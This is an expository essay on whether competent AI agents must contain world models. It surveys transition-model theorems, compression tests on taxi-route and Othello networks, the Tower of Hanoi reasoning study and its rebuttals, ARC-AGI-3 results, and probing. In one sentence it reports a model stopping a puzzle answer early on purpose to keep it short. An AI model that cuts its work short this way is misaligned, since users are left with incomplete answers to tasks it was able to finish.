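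No agent can be sure of achieving every goal in an unpredictable environment, so the theorem compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is the failure rate, a number between 0 and 1. This must hold for every goal of depth n or less. With δ = 0.1, for instance, if the best possible agent has a 60 per cent chance of achieving a goal, the agent must have at least a 54 per cent chance.

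Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.07 |
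| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

An error of 0.24 is large enough that, at depth 11, an agent could treat a fair coin as one that lands heads about three times in four. At depth 101 the guarantee is useful, and even a poor agent must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are deep enough. The last row shows a gap in the guarantee. The possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may act as if an event that happens once in a hundred tries never happens.

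### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose an experimenter does not know how slippery the floor is at position 2. She puts the walker at position 4 and gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. Either it moves right at once and then at most k of ten attempts to step right from position 2 succeed, or it moves left at once and then more than k of ten such attempts succeed.

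After its first move, the agent cannot affect the number of successes. It can only keep returning to position 2 and trying again. So its first move shows which alternative it bets on.

If the success rate is 30 per cent, the chance of at most two successes in ten attempts is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. The best agent therefore moves left when k is 0, 1 or 2, and right when k is 3 or more. The experimenter raises k one step at a time, sees the agent switch at 3, and estimates the success rate as 3/10.

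An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point. If it moved right when k was 2, its chance of success would be 38 per cent, far below nine-tenths of the best possible 62 per cent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could switch at either 2 or 3, so the experimenter's estimate might be 20 per cent instead of 30. More attempts give a finer estimate. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the first move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

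The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and outcome until she has the whole transition model. She never has to look inside the agent or let it finish a task.

Economists and statisticians have long inferred beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts entirely at random and need not have learned anything. Their theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the probabilities recovered from its choices must be close to the real ones.

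The argument is still slightly circular. The goals in the proof are questions about transition probabilities posed as tasks, and an agent that answers all such questions well obviously contains the answers in some form. The theorem is interesting mainly because these questions are a small part of an ordinary-looking range of goals, so an agent that can pursue any goal up to a certain depth can also answer them.

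### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals that must be achieved in its next step. To do this perfectly, it needs to know only the best action for each state and each set of target states. If the target is position 3 and the walker is at 2, the best action is to step right, whether that works 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent, because no other action works at all. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so nobody could infer the probability from it.

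Knowing which action is best is still a kind of knowledge, since it ranks the actions, but it doesn't narrow down how likely any of them is to succeed.

This helps show where Brooks's slogan holds. In the theorem's environments, an agent can always observe its current state, so it never needs to store it. But it can't observe how often an untried action will work. A robot that only has to avoid the next obstacle can manage by responding to what it sees. The maintenance robot has to choose between a difficult repair and a long search before starting either, and it can't tell which is more likely to succeed just by looking at the broken machine.

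It matters that the agent must commit itself on its first move. If it could test the floor before betting, it would need only a good way to learn the success rate. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent that cannot learn an accurate model in advance will need to do some of its learning during the task.

### An experiment with 20 states

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simplified version of the method to extract a transition model from each agent's choices.

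With goals of depth 10, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for the least-trained agents and 0.066 for the most-trained. At depth 600, the error fell to 0.031 for the most-trained agents but only to 0.155 for the least-trained. Deeper goals measure the probabilities an agent acts on more precisely, but the error remains if those probabilities are wrong.

None of the agents met the theorem's conditions. At every depth they failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked well, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet the conditions. Good average performance may therefore be enough for extraction to work, at least in a small environment like this one.

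However, every agent in the experiment was model-based. It estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with them, and the procedure recovered these estimates from its choices without access to them. The experiment is therefore not evidence that agents without models acquire them. Testing agents trained only to choose actions, with no component for predicting states, would have been more informative. The proof covers such agents if they are good enough.

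### Changed environments

A year earlier, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that face changes in the environment instead of new goals. Their agent, which could be a program that classifies medical images, observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. It then has to decide well after outside changes, such as someone fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by some amount, and it knows which change occurred.

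They proved that for almost all such tasks, the best decisions under every mixture of these changes are enough to determine a full causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including which variables directly influence which. If the decisions fall slightly short of the best, the model is approximate and may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the payoffs vary but not their average. They also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions.

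A simple case shows why causes matter. Suppose 60 per cent of a clinic's patients have a disease, and the same patients, and no others, have a rash. A program that diagnoses the disease from the rash will always be right, whether the disease causes the rash or the rash causes the disease. Then someone gives every patient an ointment that removes the rash. If the disease causes the rash, 60 per cent of patients are still ill, and the best guess for each patient is "ill". If the rash causes the disease, the ointment has prevented it, and the best guess is "healthy". No amount of data from before the ointment can settle which guess is right, but if a program makes the right one, we can infer from it which way the causation runs.

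Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. For example, when two features of a state change in the same step, the transition probabilities can be the same whichever feature influences the other. An agent can plan perfectly with those probabilities and still not know what would happen if somebody changed one feature directly. Similarly, the corridor's list of legal moves is enough for any goal as long as the wall stays in place.

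This suggests a series of increasingly demanding models, each matched to a wider range of abilities, more than a single boundary between having a model and not having one. The comparison is rough, though, because the theorems use different set-ups. The 2024 theorem applies only when the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, so it does not cover an agent walking down a corridor. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where mediation means that the decision affects the payoff through the environment.

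### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent may act at random, its failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives of every bet would win half the time, because exactly one alternative comes true. It would therefore do at least half as well as the best agent, but nothing could be learned from its choices. Below one half, the guarantee holds but is weaker. For a true probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

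Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. In the slippery corridor, the agent could bet on either one success or a run of failures. At a success rate of 30 per cent, one success has a probability of 0.30, three failures in a row 0.34, and four in a row 0.24. The best agent therefore prefers to bet on three failures over one success, and on one success over four failures. These two choices show that the success rate lies between 28 and 32 per cent.

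The result about hidden states is stranger. Suppose every position in the corridor looks the same to the agent, so it cannot tell where it is. Cifuentes proves that if the agent is good enough at the same goals, it must still encode the transition probabilities. It only has to get the bet right. After its first move, it can achieve the goals by moving at random, because there is no time limit and it is bound to pass through position 2 often enough.

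Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and traces it to how the goals are worded. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a corridor where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without encoding any probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. The extension makes the theorem more general, but it also shows that the proof requires little skill at navigating the world.

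### A lookup table with a world model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. One could take this to mean that task performance and world models do not differ in kind, at least when the tasks are varied enough, since performing well on them guarantees having a world model.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but "not its specific use", and they make no claims about what the agent knows. An agent could compute its policy by planning, running a neural network or looking up the answer. The proof depends only on which actions the policy returns, so it applies equally to a lookup table. The agent they construct for immediate goals is itself built from a table of best actions.

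A table for every goal would be impossibly large, but the proof uses only a few goals. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 4 × 10^30 goals with a single step, and Cifuentes notes that the total grows doubly exponentially with depth. The proof's goals cover 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 50 attempts per bet (a depth of 101), each combination needs about 50 first moves, so a table of 100,000 entries would cover them all from a given starting state. Another 400 entries would record which action to take in each state to reach each other state.

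This table would fit on a phone and would do everything the proof requires of an agent. An experimenter could extract a transition model from it with errors of at most about 0.07, and a planner could then use that model to pursue any goal in the environment. But the table itself would be no use for a goal it has no entry for, however simple. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks can provide enough knowledge to generalise "in principle" to any task, but the table contains that knowledge and still has no way to apply it to new goals.

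The table would also cope badly with change. Suppose the probability of one transition rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A planner would revise its estimates for one action and recalculate everything else. In the table, 15 of the 50 first moves for that transition would now be wrong, and changing a single number could not correct them. The two-door test exposed a similar limitation in the successor representation by changing which door led where. The 2025 theorem does not apply to that test because it assumes fixed transition probabilities. The 2024 theorem does concern changed environments, but a table with a separate set of entries for each announced change could meet its conditions to any desired accuracy.

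The theorem's implications for Block's conversation machine depend on what counts as a model. If a system has a model whenever someone could work out facts about the world from its choices, Block's table probably has one, since its sensible answers to questions about bridges and tides would be a good source of facts about them. The table would then no longer be an example of performance without a model. But Block objected to how the machine produces its replies, and this definition does not change how it does so. If a model has to be an internal state that the system updates and relies on, the table has none, and the theorem does not show that a competent agent must have one.

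So the theorem counts against separability only for the weaker kind of model. It does not rule out separability in the other direction, since an agent may have an accurate model but plan too badly to meet the theorem's conditions. It also does not show whether systems with models work differently from systems without them, because it does not distinguish between systems that make the same choices.

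On the weaker definition, which Ryle might have accepted, whether an agent has a world model depends only on what it would do across a wide range of goals. General competence and having a world model then seem to be the same thing, but only because the definition ignores how the agent works, so this equivalence can't settle a dispute about internal mechanisms.

Richens and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method doesn't examine a system's internal workings. It can be used on systems whose weights are secret, and it avoids the worry that a probe might be doing the computation itself. They also warn that researchers who look for world models by changing a network's internal state risk circular reasoning, because expecting the behaviour to change consistently amounts to assuming a causal world model. This warning seems too strong, because an experimenter who resets the corridor counter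 can check whether its next answers fit the new position instead of assuming that they will.

### From small environments to real systems

The proof also depends on conditions that few real environments meet. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which the bets require because the agent has to be able to return and try again fifty times. Sokoban fails this condition, and so does any task in which something can break permanently. Real environments also change, and nobody can list all their states. Richens and colleagues expect such complications to make general competence harder to achieve, which is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

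Competence is a demanding condition too. A language model that writes software well may be very bad at betting on how many of fifty attempts will succeed. Its failure rate over all goals would then be close to 1, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about it. It might still have a world model, but this argument could not establish that. The 20-state experiment gives some reason to think that models can be extracted from imperfect agents, but those agents already used a model to plan.

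The theorem implies that if a real system does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of long tasks, without practising them first, its choices must contain information about how its environment works. A complete table of choices for so many tasks is infeasible, so the system must produce them in some more compact way. It could store the transition probabilities and plan with them, but nobody has proved that this is the only compact way. A network might instead have many partial rules that together lead it to the right choices, with no part of it corresponding to any single probability.

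## Tests on behaviour

A network may score equally well on familiar inputs whether it has a world model or many partial rules. In the corridor, a large enough set of rules about recent moves fails only on unusual sequences, which are rare in random walks. Testing on unseen sequences does not help much if they come from the same source as the training data, because the unusual ones will be just as rare.

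A better test uses inputs for which a world model and a set of heuristics produce different outputs, as devaluation tests do with rats. The results also need a human comparison, because if competent people fail a test, a machine's failure does not show that it lacks something they have.

### Different routes to the same state

Positions 2 and 3 in the corridor allow the same next moves, so a test of whether a system distinguishes them must check sequences of at least two moves. For example, "left, left" is legal from 3 but not from 2. Sequences of two moves are enough to distinguish any pair of positions.

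In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a general theorem about such cases. Two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A finite machine can recognise the legal sequences if and only if all possible sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class. The corridor has infinitely many legal sequences, but they form only five classes, one for each position, and the sequences that have already run into a wall form a sixth.

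*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two tests on this idea. The compression test takes two sequences that end in the same state and checks whether the system allows the same continuations after both. Suppose a system forbids a fifth consecutive move right but allows every other move. The walker can reach position 5 by moving right four times, or by moving right three times, left once and right twice. The system forbids another move right after the first sequence but allows it after the second, so it fails the test.

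The distinction test takes two sequences that end in different states and examines which continuations distinguish those states. Recall is the share of the shortest such continuations that also distinguish the states for the system. Precision is the share of the system's distinctions that are correct. A device that always listed all three moves would treat all sequences alike, so it would pass every compression test but have a distinction recall of zero.

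A system that listed exactly the right next moves after every legal sequence would score perfectly on both tests, because longer continuations consist of single moves. A system whose lists are nearly right is not guaranteed to score well. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

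### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on real neural networks using records of taxi rides in Manhattan, and represented the city as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

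With pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, the networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97 per cent of cases. The other results, in per cent, were much less even:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position found by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
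|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The network trained on random walks scored 100 per cent on compression when the researchers checked only the next turn, but 50 per cent when they checked longer continuations. A test of single turns would therefore have missed all its failures to treat routes to the same place alike.

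Some of the low scores may reflect good prediction instead of a bad map. A network trained on shortest routes should give a legal but pointless U-turn almost no probability, and the tests count a turn as allowed only if its probability is above 1 per cent. That would lower distinction recall even in a network with a perfect map. It does not explain the poor compression score, because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination is the same however the taxi reached the intersection.

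The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program started with the real intersections and added real streets wherever a route followed them. When a route included an impossible turn, the program added an imaginary street to allow it. The resulting maps contained streets whose directions contradicted their compass labels and streets that would have to pass over others. The researchers then inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the networks' errors were not just random. But the procedure turns any set of routes into a map, so the result does not show that the network contains a distorted map, or any single map at all.

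The researchers also tested the effect of detours. As a network gave directions, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability, provided the destination could still be reached. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement at each turn, the network trained on shortest routes completed 66 per cent of its routes, compared with 99 per cent without detours. With a 10 per cent chance, it completed 6 per cent. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so at the 1 per cent rate roughly a third of the routes would have included a detour, and about a third failed. By this rough calculation, a single detour was almost always enough to make a route fail.

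The network trained on random walks completed 51 per cent of its routes even when the chance of replacement was 75 per cent. Its training data included wandering routes, so detours differed less from what it was trained on. It also had about 40 times as much training data as the network trained on shortest routes, so the type of route may not be the only reason for the difference. But the network trained on routes with traffic handled detours no better than the shortest-route network, although it had 14 times as much data and was as large as the random-walk network.

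The same contrast appears in the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing disks on an 8 × 8 board. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
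| Championship | 0 | 65 | 27 | 100 | 5 |
| Artificial | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Older tests had not distinguished these networks. A likely reason for the difference is that champions play only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can predict their games without learning to work out the board in general. Games between good players may therefore be less useful for learning the rules than games of aimless moves.

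When a network passes, as the second Othello network did, its outputs depend on the state and not on how that state was reached, at least in the cases sampled. A network that used a state representation would behave this way, but shallow heuristics probably would not. Failure shows that no single record of the state controls the outputs, though the network may still contain such a record. Even in networks that failed, a probe could find the taxi's position more than 90 per cent of the time, so the position was apparently encoded but the outputs also depended on other things.

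People would pass some versions of these tests and fail others. A taxi driver who knows Manhattan copes easily with a detour, but she can see where she is. Anyone following 40 turns blindfolded would probably lose track, while somebody tracing the turns in pencil on a street map would not.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement, but it scored 21 per cent on compression and 56 per cent on distinction recall. It often accepted a further clue after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements possible. A careful person could pass this test by listing the six possible arrangements and crossing off those the clues rule out. The study covered only language models from 2024 or earlier and taxi networks with at most 1.5 billion weights. In 2025, Vafa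 and another group followed it with an inductive bias probe, which examines what a network assumes when learning a new task.

### Moving the paddle

Researchers can also alter a task in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it. The Breakout network, which had learned from the images on the screen, failed when its paddle was moved up a few pixels. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell takes this to mean that the network had never learned the abstract concepts of paddle, ball and bricks, and chose its actions from pixel patterns specific to the original game.

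The failure shows that the network's skill depended on the exact height of the paddle, which has almost nothing to do with how the game works, but it is weaker evidence that the network had no model. A system might predict the ball's path accurately but be unable to find a paddle in an unfamiliar place, just as the corridor counter would fail if somebody renamed "left", even though its counting rule would be intact. Letting the network practise with the raised paddle could separate these explanations. If it already had a good model of the ball, it should need much less practice than an untrained network.

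Mitchell expects the change would not affect a person who had learned the game. This is very plausible, but people also depend on familiar arrangements, and most would play badly for a while if the picture were upside down. If a network still plays well after one alteration, this shows only that it does not rely on the feature that changed.

Alterations are more informative when researchers have a particular heuristic in mind. Mitchell describes a 2019 study of a network that judged whether one sentence implied another. The network did very well on the standard examples, partly by checking how many words the sentences shared. Its performance fell sharply on sentences chosen so that this heuristic would not work. For instance, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" share all their words, but neither implies the other. A competent reader has no difficulty with such pairs, and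 a network that gets enough of them right cannot be relying on shared words alone.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A system may have a correct rule and still fail when it has to apply the rule many times. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) looked for such failures in reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

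The best-known behavioural test is the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, she moves the top seven to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third, then moves the seven on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks need 31, seven need 127 and eight need 255.

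Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks. But all the reasoning models almost never succeeded beyond a certain size, typically seven or eight disks. As they approached that size, they wrote out less of their reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Claude also made its first error within 50 moves on the 12-disk puzzle but after more than 100 on the 10-disk one, which is odd for a system following a single method. On another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions, it made an error after about four moves.

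The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it, and he regards these results as confirmation. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he points out that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are widely available online and that Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957. He warns that success with four disks can mislead people into thinking a model has found a general solution. He also quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over increasing lengths without reliably learning the algorithm.

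Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributes the models' failures to the design of the experiment. Lawsen is clearly right about one flaw. The original study included river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and marked the models wrong for failing them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from their revised version, but the models were already mostly failing at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

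Lawsen also complained that long solutions can exceed the number of tokens a model may write, and that models sometimes stop early on purpose. In one replication, a model's output said it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. But a move takes about ten tokens, so a complete eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 of the 64,000 available. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. This may explain some failures, but a decision to stop would not produce illegal moves. The models typically went wrong after about 40 of the 255 moves, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the errors as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences.

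Occasional slips alone do not seem to explain the collapse. Small error rates do add up over long answers, and Lawsen notes that a system that is 99.99 per cent accurate on each token has only a 37 per cent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. But the solution to the eight-disk puzzle consists of two seven-disk solutions with one move between them. By Marcus's reading of the graphs, Claude solved slightly less than 80 per cent of seven-disk puzzles. If it slipped at the same rate with eight disks, it should have solved about 60 per cent, but it solved almost none. The first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution are the same as the seven-disk solution with two pegs swapped. A model with a general method could reuse what it did before, while one relying on familiar lists of moves might not.

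Lawsen obtained much better results by asking for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, though the test was small. Shojaee and colleagues object that models have probably seen such programs in training, and that using tools is different from reasoning. Both sets of results make sense if a solver needs a procedure and a record of where the disks are. The models could state the procedure, perhaps from memory. When they wrote a program, a computer kept the record, but when they listed moves they had to keep it themselves. This would also explain why giving them the procedure did not help.

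Human performance complicates the argument for both sides. Marcus accepts that many people make mistakes with eight disks, though he says a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle. He replies that people fail for lack of memory, which computers have in abundance, and that we build computers to be more reliable than we are. Reliability is a fair standard for a tool, but failing to meet it does not show that a system lacks a world model. A person playing with real disks also has an advantage because she can look at the pegs, while the models had to work out the position from their own lists.

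A model could pass this Tower of Hanoi test without a world model, because each puzzle size has a single starting position and a stored list of 502 moves solves every puzzle with up to eight disks. Starting from random arrangements would be a better test, since eight disks can stand in 6,561 legal positions. A failure at a given size shows that a model cannot apply its procedure reliably for that long without help. This limits what anyone can trust it to do, but the cause could be a poor record of the state, a poor procedure or a decision to take shortcuts.

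Two readers who commented on Marcus's article reported that later attempts produced correct solutions for eight and nine disks, one of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote code. These are isolated anecdotes, but the models in the Apple study are now well over a year old, and newer ones have done very well on longer and less familiar puzzles.

### Games without instructions

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at any particular task. A system can become very skilled at one task through an enormous amount of practice, so its skill alone is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. This distinction is not the same as the one between performing a task and having a model of it. The corridor counter, for example, has a perfect model of its walker's position but cannot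 learn anything. Still, a system that quickly masters an unfamiliar environment must find out how that environment works, so fast learning is better evidence of modelling than practised skill is.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests based on his distinction. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test, a collection of 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. A player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also ran random play for a million steps to make sure that luck alone could not complete any level after the first.

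According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the test scores each level by dividing the human's number of actions by the machine's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine scores 1 per cent. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 per cent.

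A game score can overstate or understate how well a model understands the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports on recordings of 160 attempts by two models, both of which scored below half a per cent. The models often worked out what an action did, for example that a key rotated an object, but not what the rotation was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model kept to a version of its mistaken theory and never recovered. The analysts identified such theories from the models' written reasoning, which does not always match how a model reaches its decisions, but the failure on the second level is consistent with the mistaken theory.

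Finishing one level does not show that a player understands the game. Finishing all the levels in few actions is much stronger evidence, because later levels expose false theories of how it works and the scoring penalises blind search.

Low scores turned out to be weaker evidence about the models than they seemed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's difficulty to the harness, the software that connects it to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, dropped the oldest moves from view, so the model had to make sense of the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3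 per cent.

In September 2026, OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went much further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, the best score was 99.9 per cent. A news report by EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two figures on 28 October. They come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full results allow a fairer comparison:

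| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The network's weights are the same in both columns, so the gap must come from what the model retains between turns. Extra reasoning makes almost no difference with the Adapter. With the Standard harness, the highest reasoning settings help a lot, perhaps because the model has to reconstruct lost information. Similarly, if somebody erased a corridor counter's count after every move and let it keep only a written note, its rule would be intact, but its answers would depend on the quality of the note.

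Some harnesses supply competence that the model lacks. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-designed harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The knowledge of the known game came largely from the harness's designers. The Provider Adapter, however, contains no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet making the same distinction. He rejects harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Astra learned about each game by playing it, though the ability to keep and use that knowledge belongs to the network and its memory together.

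The Adapter also makes the comparison with people more equal, since human players remember their recent thoughts. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that machines would need far more exploration than people even in games the machines solved, and acknowledges that this was wrong.

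Practice may still explain part of the rise. Newer models appeared after the format of the test became public, and their developers could have trained them on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* makes this case about the two earlier versions of the test. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, referred to the correct colours for the numbers in a puzzle, though nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent on the new test in July, shows a hint of the same problem. It improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on the new test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Learning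 new games of a certain type may itself be a skill that a system can practise, so Chollet's distinction is hard to enforce once developers know what type of game to expect.

Astra could not have learned from practice on similar games where the objects stood in a new one, and its notes show some of what it worked out. They recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way the player faced, which together make a state representation. When ARC Prize also let Astra run code, it wrote a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards, which is a transition model, and another that compared the predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. Under the Standard harness, the notes are the main thing Astra carries from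 turn to turn, so a researcher could change a coordinate in them and see whether its next moves suited the false position or the true one.

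## Tests on internal mechanism

Astra's notes are ordinary text, so a researcher can read and change them. A neural network's internal activity is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers train probes to find out what information it carries. They then change the activity to test whether the network's outputs depend on that information.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that receives the moves of a board game encodes what is on a particular square. She chooses one layer of the network and runs the network on thousands of games. After each move, she records the layer's activity x, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and labels it with what was really on the square. A linear probe then computes a score for each possible label:

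score = w · x + b

For each label, the probe calculates a score by multiplying each number in x by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant b. It predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constants until its predictions match the labels as often as possible, but does not change the network. The researcher then tests the probe on games she kept out of its training.

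The researcher also needs to know how well a probe would do if the network had learned nothing about the board. She can compare the probe with a fixed guess, such as always answering "empty" for a square that is usually empty. A stricter comparison is with a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

The choice of training examples also affects what a probe detects. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a text about a politician is also about a person and probably about politics. A probe trained to detect politicians may instead detect people or politics, unless the contrasting examples rule this out.

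Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the network encodes the information, not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, the researcher changes the network's activity until the probe decodes a different state of the world, then lets the network finish its computation and checks whether the output is correct for that state. The computer scientist Kenneth Li has compared this to a story about a crow that sits outside a window while two friends call out their moves in a board game. The crow begins to call out legal moves, and the friends find seeds on its perch arranged like the pieces on their board. If they rearrange the seeds and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement, they have good reason to think it uses the seeds to choose its moves.

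### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a network they called Othello-GPT. In Othello, each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some computation.

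Othello-GPT is an eight-layer model trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello, given only the names of the squares played so far, such as C5. It received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent before training.

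Memorisation could not explain the model's low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without any games that open at C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences that were not in its training data.

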